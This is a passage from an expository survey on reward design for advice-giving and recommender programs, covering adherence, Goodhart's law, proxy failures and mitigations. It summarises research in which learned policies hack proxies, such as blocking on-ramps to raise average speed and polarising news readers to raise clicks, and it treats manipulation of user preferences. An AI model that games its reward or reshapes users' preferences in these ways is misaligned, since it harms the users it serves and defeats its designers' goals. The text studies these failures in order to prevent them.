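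Chen and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of Flappy Bird, in which simulated players steer a bird past walls and collect stars. One player always went for the nearest stars, and the other concentrated on avoiding walls. With $\beta=0.3$, the program mostly left the star collector alone in the stretch with few walls and the cautious player alone in the stretch with few stars.

They also bound how long the program needs to learn. Suppose that it knows how the environment works and what the person does unprompted, but not how often she follows advice. An *episode* is one run of $H$ decisions, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and each decision earns between 0 and 1. With high probability, the number of episodes in which the advice falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible total is at most about

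$$\frac{H^2S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues compare this with two general-purpose methods that make no use of the problem's structure, whose bounds are $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ and $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$. Their bound is smaller than the first by a factor of $H$. It is smaller than the second only if there are fewer than $H^2$ states, which is true of the game, with its 140 states and about 20 steps.

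The improvement depends on a proof that the best achievable reward never falls when people become more willing to follow advice. The program can therefore start by estimating full adherence and lower that estimate as people refuse advice, which makes it an optimistic learning algorithm.

With 140 decisions per person, 16 states, two actions and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives about ten million people, which is very large for a trial. This is a worst-case bound, and a real program might need far fewer people, but the bound offers no assurance about a trial with 79 participants.

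If the program has to learn everything, including how the environment works, Chen and colleagues give a bound of about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with a further factor in the full theorem that grows with $S$. In return, the same data give near-optimal advice for every value of the penalty $\beta$, so a user can change it without retraining the program.

### What people reveal by departing from advice

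All these models treat a refusal as chance or habit, but people also refuse because they know something the program doesn't. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, study how a program can learn from such refusals, using a navigation app as their example. The app has live traffic data, while local drivers know the roads, including the ones that are empty because they are dangerous. The app can observe which way the driver went, but not how good the trip was.

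In their model there are two routes, and the advantage of one over the other for driver number $t$ is

$$x_t k+z_t$$

Here $x_t$ describes the trip and is available to both the app and the drivers. The traffic, $z_t$, is available only to the app, and $k$ represents local knowledge that only the drivers have. The app keeps an interval of possible values for $k$ and narrows it whenever a driver's choice rules some of them out.

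Suppose the app only names the route it estimates to be better. While its estimate of $k$ is poor, drivers often ignore the recommendation, and the app learns from their choices. Once the estimate is fairly good, drivers do best to follow the recommendation even if they know it is slightly off, because the app's traffic data outweigh the error. Their choices then reveal almost nothing about $k$. Komiyama and Noda prove that if the interval for $k$ has width $w$, the chance that the next driver's choice narrows it is at most about $e^{-C/w}$ for some constant $C$. Learning therefore practically stops when $w$ is around $1/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of drivers. Each driver still loses about $w^2$ on average, so total regret is at least $T$ divided by a power of $\log T$, which is nearly proportional to the number of drivers.

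A third message fixes this by telling the driver that the two routes look about equally good. She then has to rely on her own knowledge, so her choice shows roughly whether $k$ is above or below the middle of the app's interval. The app sends this message with a probability proportional to $w$, so about $1/w$ drivers use the app between one substantial narrowing of the interval and the next. Each loses about $w^2$, so together they lose about $w$. Since $w$ shrinks by at least a sixth each time, the total loss stays below a constant, however many drivers there are. In one simulated setting, the third message removed 99% of the loss.

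The result depends on all drivers being experts and interpreting each message perfectly. In the data, a new resident who follows the app onto a dangerous road looks the same as a local who has judged the road safe. Still, the mechanism probably matters beyond navigation, because users may always comply with a system that always names one option, and the system then learns nothing from their choices.

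### Adherence as a reward

Designers can usually count how often people follow advice, but the effect on people's welfare may take years to appear. Designers may therefore be tempted to reward the program for adherence, and some theory seems to support this. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the return never falls as $\theta$ rises, and they suggest that raising compliance is always beneficial.

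The proof assumes that the program has the right model and the right reward, and that it recalculates its advice for each adherence level $\theta$. If the advice stays fixed, higher adherence can lower the return. In the two-drug example, raising $\theta$ from 25% to 50% lowers the return from 0.325 to 0.275.

A program rewarded for adherence can also easily score well by recommending what people already do. If it tells a clinician to keep prescribing the old drug, it gets perfect adherence without changing the treatment.

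A designer can't justify the reward by showing that people who follow the advice do better. Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, point out that people who choose to take a drug in a trial tend to be healthier to begin with. A designer can instead randomise the recommendation and compare everyone who received it with everyone who didn't. They cite a US job-training study in which 60% of the people assigned to training took it, against about 2% of the control group. If the assigned group went on to earn 580 dollars more on average (an invented figure), dividing by the 58-point difference in uptake would give an estimated effect of 1,000 dollars per additional person trained. This works only if the assignment affects earnings through the training alone.

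Ngo and colleagues also drop the assumption of a fixed adherence level. In their model, people comply when they expect to benefit. A planner can persuade sceptics to comply by mixing a few experimental recommendations with many based on earlier results that people can't see. Regret against the best treatment then grows only with the square root of the number of people. Ngo and colleagues say no method can achieve this if compliance never changes. But in their model the treatment has the same effect on everyone, so nobody has a good medical reason to refuse it.

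Some refusals are well founded. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review field studies of overrides, mostly from retail and logistics. The merchants mentioned earlier lost money on average by overriding their tool, but their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were growing and lowered them on products in decline, probably because merchants know more than the tool about products with little sales history. Another study concluded that letting store managers depart from automatic stock orders may raise profits, because the managers have better information. In medicine, failing to follow advice can do clear harm. The World Health Organization notes that as few as half of patients with chronic illness keep to their treatment in the long run, and that the health of those who don't suffers.

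At Alibaba's warehouses, a program recommended a box size for each order without allowing for items that fold or squash. Workers sometimes chose a smaller box, which saved material, and sometimes a larger one, perhaps because it was easier to pack. A reward for adherence would penalise both choices equally. The researchers instead changed the recommendation when workers were more than 50% likely to override it. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The packing time is better evidence that the change helped, since the program could have reduced non-adherence further by recommending whichever box each worker was about to pick.

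## Why a proxy reward comes apart from the user's welfare

The problem with rewarding adherence is an example of *Goodhart's law*, best known as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control.

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a proxy fails, but in 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them. Advising people brings two further problems, because their choices don't always show what they want on reflection and the advice can change what they want.

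### High scores are partly luck

Suppose an adviser chooses among options whose true welfare $W$ varies around an average of 0 with variance 1. It can't see $W$, only a score $P=W+N$, where $N$ is an independent error with the same mean and variance. If both are normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[W\mid P=p]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}\;p=\frac{p}{2}$$

An option that scores 3 therefore has an expected welfare of 1.5. The errors average zero over all options, but they are positive on average among the high scorers, whose scores are high partly because of their welfare and partly because of error. This is the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone.

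The gap between an option's score and its value to the user widens as the adviser has more options to choose from. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 options scores 2.2 and is worth 1.1 to the user. The highest-scoring of 1,000 scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3, whereas a program that could measure welfare directly would find an option worth 3.2.

So far the adviser overestimates welfare, but the option with the highest score still has the highest expected welfare. The adviser starts to choose badly when some scores are noisier than others. An option that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected welfare of 1.6. The adviser instead picks the option above that scores 3, which has an expected welfare of 1.5. In a video feed, the noisy scores might belong to new videos that few people have watched.

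*Embedded Agency* describes this form as seemingly the easiest to overcome, since a designer can shrink each score towards the average with the formula above. That requires knowing how large the errors are. Repetition also gives some protection to a program that learns online, because an option that was merely lucky will do worse the next time. But repetition doesn't correct an error in the proxy itself. If people always watch a certain kind of video for longer than it is worth to them, more data will make the program's estimate of their watch time more precise without correcting that error.

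El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a proxy very hard also depends on how common extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if over-optimising is useless for the true goal and *strong* if it is harmful. Suppose the normal errors above are replaced with errors from a Cauchy distribution, in which huge values are fairly common. An option that scores 3 then has an expected welfare of about 0.7, but one that scores 10 has only about 0.2, because such a high score is almost certainly due to a large error. With normal errors, the option scoring 10 would have an expected welfare of 5.

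These calculations assume that the error is independent of the option's true welfare. This assumption often fails when the error comes from something the designers left out. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the law without assuming independence.

### What the reward leaves out

A recommender that ranks activities by value alone can leave the user worse off because it ignores the cost of travel. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, write the user's net benefit as the value of the activity minus the cost of travel, plus a random term. They argue that the signals standard recommenders optimise, such as clicks and ratings, tend to track the value and carry little information about the cost. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 8 to the user and takes 6 units of time and money to reach, while a nearby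 café is worth 5 and takes 1. Ranking by value alone favours the restaurant, which gives the user a net benefit of 2 instead of the café's 4.

Uğurel and Yabe propose that a recommender should make a suggestion only if it passes a test. One version of the test requires a sufficiently high probability that the user won't end up worse off than if she had stayed at home. The other limits how far the suggestion may fall short of her best alternative. If nothing passes, the recommender offers nothing or something safer. They try these rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real person would have enjoyed without the recommendation.

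Some omissions from a proxy reward are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, though it may score them equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two clean. The paper's rule of thumb for this example is that the omitted details must together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes.

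Harm is more likely when the things a proxy omits compete with the included ones for time or money. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some of the features people care about can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The conditions include that each further gain in an included feature is worth less and takes more from the other features.

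Manheim and Garrabrant's list has no separate entry for omission. An omitted quantity that varies at random between options acts like the error $N$ above. If the quantity instead gets worse as the program raises the proxy, the problem is closer to their extremal form.

### Beyond the range that anyone checked

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks welfare in the behaviour they have seen, but optimisation can lead the program to behave in new ways for which the proxy no longer tracks welfare. This is the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law. According to *Embedded Agency*, it is harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

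The Oralytics score caps the credit for brushing time because, although brushing for 120 seconds is better than brushing for 60, that doesn't mean ten minutes is better still. A designer can set such a cap only if someone has already worked out when more of the measured behaviour stops helping the user.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, discuss a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so a sensible designer could easily choose it as the proxy. But when a learning program optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and commuting times ended up longer than before. They report the same pattern in other simulations, including one of blood glucose control.

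In a 2022 study cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and co-authors deliberately built flawed proxies for nine simulated settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some of these experiments, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so comparing the two early in training would not have revealed the problem.

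### Correlation without causation, and gaming

Suppose people who often open a toothbrushing app also brush well, perhaps only because motivated people do both. A program rewarded for app openings could then increase openings without making anybody's teeth cleaner. This is the *causal* form of the problem, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal.

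Random exploration lets the program estimate how its prompts affect app openings, but not whether app openings affect brushing. The designers assumed that they do when they chose the reward. To test that assumption, they would have to measure brushing itself under different advice.

In the *adversarial* form, people deliberately raise the proxy. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a story from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The organisation being measured can do the same. Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that reject their best applicants to appear more selective. Content creators on online platforms have a similar motive to work out what the ranking rewards.

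### A health score that predicted cost

A well-documented case of a bad proxy in medicine involves a prediction model that gave each patient a risk score. The model was not a reinforcement learner, because it didn't try out actions or learn from their results. The case is still relevant because the model's designers had to choose a measurable stand-in for need, just as the designer of a reward does.

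American health systems use such scores to select patients for care-management programmes, which have limited places and give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The software covered 70 million US patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*.

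Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score had measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model's *label*, the outcome it learned to predict, was the cost of future care. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups. More data or a better algorithm would not have fixed the problem, because a perfect prediction of cost would still reproduce the gap in spending.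 Shrinking the scores towards the average would not have fixed it either, because the errors systematically disadvantaged Black patients.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues showed that using a more direct measure of medical need as the label makes the selection both fairer and more accurate. The rise from 17.7% to 46.5% is an estimate of who would get help if equal scores meant equal illness, not a measured effect of changing the label, which may achieve only part of that rise. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

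Later research has tried to detect such labels earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a question on whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the same case and examines which patient characteristics a score should use when its label is distorted. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for comparing three candidate labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased label.

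A reinforcement learner could do more damage with the same proxy than a model that only predicts cost. The predictive model misdirects help, but an adviser rewarded for lowering cost might learn to discourage people from seeking care, because doing so lowers cost very effectively.

### Choices that people don't endorse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can serve people badly even if it sincerely wants to make them happy, because it has to infer what they want from what they do. In an example close to theirs, a party host sees that a guest has eaten most of a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away.

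In their model, a user looks at one item after another, and two systems in her mind decide whether she continues. The impulsive one makes her move on to the next item automatically with probability $p$, which they call the *moreishness* of the content. Otherwise the reflective one decides. After each item there is a probability of $1-q$ that she has had enough and gets nothing more out of the session. Until then, an item is worth $\bar v$ to her on average. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her expected utility from a session, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are

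$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the items she looks at after she has had enough. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

Take invented values of $\bar v=1.5$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$, and let the platform try out content that differs only in how moreish it is.

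| Moreishness $p$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average session length (items) | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| User's utility | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the user gets less out of them, until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility, the same as if she had never opened the app.

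Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the content has no moreishness but holds her interest for longer, so that sessions again average 14 items, her utility is 7. A platform that sees only session length can't distinguish her from the user in the table whose utility is 1. An independent browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed to help her would have the same problem.

More moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If $\bar v$ rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in $p$, the user's utility rises from 5 at $p=0$ to 6 at $p=0.5$, then falls to zero at about $p=0.9$. Session length is therefore a good proxy for utility only up to $p=0.5$, so this is also an example of the extremal form.

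These results come from a theoretical model without user data. The model assumes that items are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the user can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to her. It also treats the reflective system's preferences as her real ones, so impulsive enjoyment doesn't count towards her welfare. If an hour of silly videos does have some value, the gap between engagement and welfare is smaller than in the model.

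### Advice that changes what people want

So far, we have treated users' preferences as fixed. If advice can change them, an adviser that plans ahead can also raise its reward by making people easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. They say that a program exploits it if, in some situation, it has learned to give different advice than it would have learned to give if advice had no effect on preferences.

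Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has five users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. Each user has a probability of clicking on an article from each source. For the strongly left-wing user, this probability starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two. The program makes 30 successive recommendations to a user, and clicks count as reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in an effect based on studies of social media. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own, up to a probability of 0.75.

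Researchers trained a program with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on, and switched to left-wing articles after they had become more partisan. It learned a tampering strategy for every user except the centrist.

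A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses the program $8\times0.3=2.4$ expected clicks. If those eight articles raised the user's click probability from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75 (the speed of that rise is invented here), 15 later left-wing articles would bring in an extra $15\times0.35=5.25$ expected clicks. A contextual bandit would have no incentive to give up the earlier clicks for the later ones.

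The simulation shows that a program can find such a strategy if one exists, but not that one exists for real readers. The polarising effect was an assumption, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their version of it as greatly simplified.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preference as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near 130°. At each step, users drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy, an idea from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users whose preferences are near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximise long-run engagement.

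They then scored each user's choices against three sets of preferences: those she had at the time, those she started with, and those she would have developed with random recommendations. They used the last set to approximate how her tastes would change naturally.

| Average total score | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
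| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. It had moved almost everyone to the same part of the circle. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way but less strongly, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

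The recommender in the last column was also rewarded for choices that scored well on the other two measures. It got about 30% less engagement but stayed much closer to what users had initially wanted. A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also had a model estimate them from users' choices. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the unpenalised long-run one, scoring it 1.28 by initial preferences instead of −0.08.

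Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may differ. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this kind of manipulation occurs in practice.

It is also hard to say which changes in a user's preferences are bad. A penalty for any departure from initial preferences would count against a recommender that helped someone discover opera. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a related problem with rewarding a program according to a model of the user's original tastes. If the user becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own, the program will keep serving her old tastes. For a health coach, changing what people want may be the goal, since someone who comes to like brushing their teeth needs fewer prompts.

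### When a proxy can't be hacked

With so many ways for a proxy to fail, one would like a guarantee that a particular proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues looked for one. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no improvement in the proxy can ever lower the true reward. The two may still disagree about ties, as when the cleaning robot's proxy ignores the kitchen.

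They prove that if the set of policies contains an *open set*, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. Roughly, the condition means that the set contains at least one policy together with every policy whose probabilities are sufficiently close to it. The set of all probabilistic policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies that come close to the best achievable return, so ignoring bad policies doesn't avoid the result.

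The reason is geometric. A policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the *occupancy measure*, is how often the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is then a point in space, and each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. An open set always has room for that step.

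For example, the proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, and the attic 90% of the time, has a true return of 2.9 and a proxy return of 1.9. Always cleaning the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 2. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return, which measures what the owner wanted, by 0.9.

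For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function has an unhackable partner that neither ranks the policies identically nor treats them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this result also requires that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on a single line. On a line, a reward that isn't constant must rise in one direction or the other, so any two such rewards rank the policies either identically or in reverse order. The correction is minor, but the paper also extends the impossibility result to planning with a flawed world model. Even with the right reward, a program that plans in an inaccurate simulator of its users can choose a policy that is worse for the real users.

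Laidlaw and colleagues call this standard "clearly too restrictive", because almost no proxy that people use in practice is equivalent to the true reward. Average speed fails the test, and so does any brushing score that ranks even one pair of policies differently from long-term dental health. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to ask whether optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than a baseline policy did, a standard that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes as less strict.

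Skalse and colleagues largely accept the objection, and call their own definition "arguably too strict". Under it, any disagreement between the two rankings makes a proxy hackable, even a disagreement about policies that nobody would ever find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes won't find a way to do that. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

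A designer therefore can't show that a proxy is safe under unlimited optimisation merely by arguing that it resembles the true reward, although the theorem doesn't predict how much harm a given proxy will do. Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who optimises a reward has to prevent hacking by restricting which policies the program may choose or by controlling how hard it optimises.

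## Limiting how hard a proxy is optimised

A proxy that does harm under unlimited optimisation may still be useful if the program doesn't optimise it too hard. Laidlaw and colleagues use their comparison with a baseline policy to work out the limit.

### Hacking relative to a baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy and the true reward to correlate over the states and actions that the baseline policy visits:

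$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]>0$$

Here $R$ is the true reward and $\tilde R$ is the proxy. Under the baseline policy $\pi_0$, their means are $m$ and $\tilde m$, and their standard deviations are $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$. The expectation is over $\mu_0$, the baseline's occupancy measure, normalised to sum to 1. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the baseline, that is, when $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R)$.

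Under this definition, the exact opposite of the true reward isn't a proxy, because its correlation is −1. Optimising it would do harm, but that wouldn't count as hacking. A disappointing policy that still beats the baseline doesn't count as hacking either.

The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the baseline never reaches, and optimisation often leads there. In the traffic simulator from the previous section, the program raised average speed by making its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

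Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on five simulated tasks. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the baseline, but optimising the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward below the baseline's. The tasks were already known examples of reward hacking, so the test shows that the definition fits known cases but does not show how common such cases are.

### A guarantee that weakens with distance

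If hacking happens where the baseline rarely goes, keeping the new policy near the baseline should help. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the true improvement in standard deviations. On the right, $g$ is the proxy's improvement, also in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the occupancy measure has moved:

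$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1$$

$\chi^2$ rises sharply when a policy often does things the baseline rarely does. If a policy spends 10% of its time on something the baseline does 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the baseline, $\chi^2$ is about 0.8. If it spends half its time on it, $\chi^2$ is about 24. If it does anything the baseline never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no protection.

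Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2=1$, the true reward has improved by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. If $\chi^2=4$, the bound is $(1-1.2)/0.8=-0.25$, so the theorem no longer rules out harm, though it doesn't predict it either. The bound reaches zero at a $\chi^2$ of about 2.8.

A weaker proxy gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor $1/r$, because the term under the square root grows as $r$ falls. Lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the first guarantee from 0.5 to 0.27.

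The bound suggests a training objective. Instead of maximising the proxy alone, the program maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The baseline's own lower bound is zero. The policy with the highest lower bound therefore can't be worse than the baseline, as long as $r$ and $\chi^2$ are right. But it may be no better, since it could be the baseline itself.

### A simulated diabetes patient

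One of the five tasks uses SimGlucose, a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. A program monitors glucose levels and gives insulin. Nobody can decline the dose, so the program is a controller rather than an adviser. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without restraint | −599.0 |
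| Trained on the proxy, close to the baseline in its actions | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, close to the baseline in the states and actions it reaches | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

When trained on the flawed proxy without restraint, the program does about eight times as badly as the baseline. When trained on the same proxy with the occupancy penalty, it achieves about 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. The figures for the trained policies are medians of five training runs.

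The penalty on actions compares the doses that the two policies would give at the same glucose level. It prevented the disaster but brought no improvement, and the runs varied so much that −74.8 is indistinguishable from the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the baseline but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Small differences accumulate, so if each dose left glucose one unit higher than the baseline's dose would have (an invented figure) and nothing offset this, glucose would be 100 units higher after 100 doses. A penalty on occupancy penalises this drift because the baseline seldom reaches such glucose levels.

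They also prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs. When they measured the distance with KL divergence, a more common formula that penalises rare behaviour less harshly, the result for states and actions together was −48.9. For this task, whether the penalty included states mattered much more than which formula it used.

In a contextual bandit, the two kinds of closeness are the same, because actions are assumed not to affect later contexts. Under that assumption, staying close to the baseline's prompting would satisfy both for Oralytics. But if prompts tire people over several weeks, two policies with similar prompting could still leave them in quite different states, as happened with the insulin doses.

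The other tasks gave mixed results. In a simulated pandemic, the baseline scored −12.26, the best occupancy penalty −10.24 and training on the true reward −2.65, so the penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the traffic simulator, penalising actions worked nearly as well as penalising occupancy.

For all these figures, the researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the one with the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy, so the −47.6 is what the method can achieve with the right strength, and it may do worse in practice.

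### Stopping before the true reward falls

A designer can also optimise the proxy in the ordinary way and stop early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when to stop, using the geometry from the previous section, where policies are points and rewards are directions. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

We can picture that solid as a room, with the true reward rising fastest to the north and the proxy rising fastest 60° east of north. Someone who walks in the proxy's direction gains 1 unit of proxy reward and 0.5 units of true reward per metre. If they then reach a wall that runs slightly south of east and follow it eastward, they still gain 0.77 units of proxy reward per metre but lose 0.17 units of true reward. The proxy hasn't changed, but the wall blocks the original path, along which both rewards rose.

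The stopping rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at policy $\pi_i$ if the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\;\lVert\tilde R\rVert$$

The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, and $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ is the gain per unit when moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the room, the gain along the wall is 0.77, which is below $\sin 60°$, or 0.87, so the walker stops at the wall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that whenever the gain is below this threshold, continuing would reduce at least one true reward within the permitted angle. Continuing while the gain is above the threshold would reduce none of them.

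If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, as it does when each step follows the steepest available route, the policy at the stopping point also has the best worst case of any policy along that path. The rule stays safe if $\theta$ is larger than the real angle, but training then stops sooner than necessary. If $\theta$ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

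The early-stopping rule was tested on small artificial problems, such as grids, trees and random MDPs, with randomly drawn rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, ordinary optimisation first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Early stopping prevented the decline every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

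Stopping early gives up so much reward because it guards against every possible true reward function within the angle, though only one is real. Most of the experiments had no decline to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method when avoiding a decline is essential, which may be truer of insulin dosing than of film recommendations. The 19.3% figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often proxies that people design would fail.

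### The worst true reward that fits

The same caution can shape training from the start. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the baseline. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst of these rewards. For a given policy, they calculate the worst case exactly, and the true improvement in standard deviations is at least

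$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

This formula and the 2025 bound use the same three quantities. For $r=0.8$ and $g=1$ they compare as follows:

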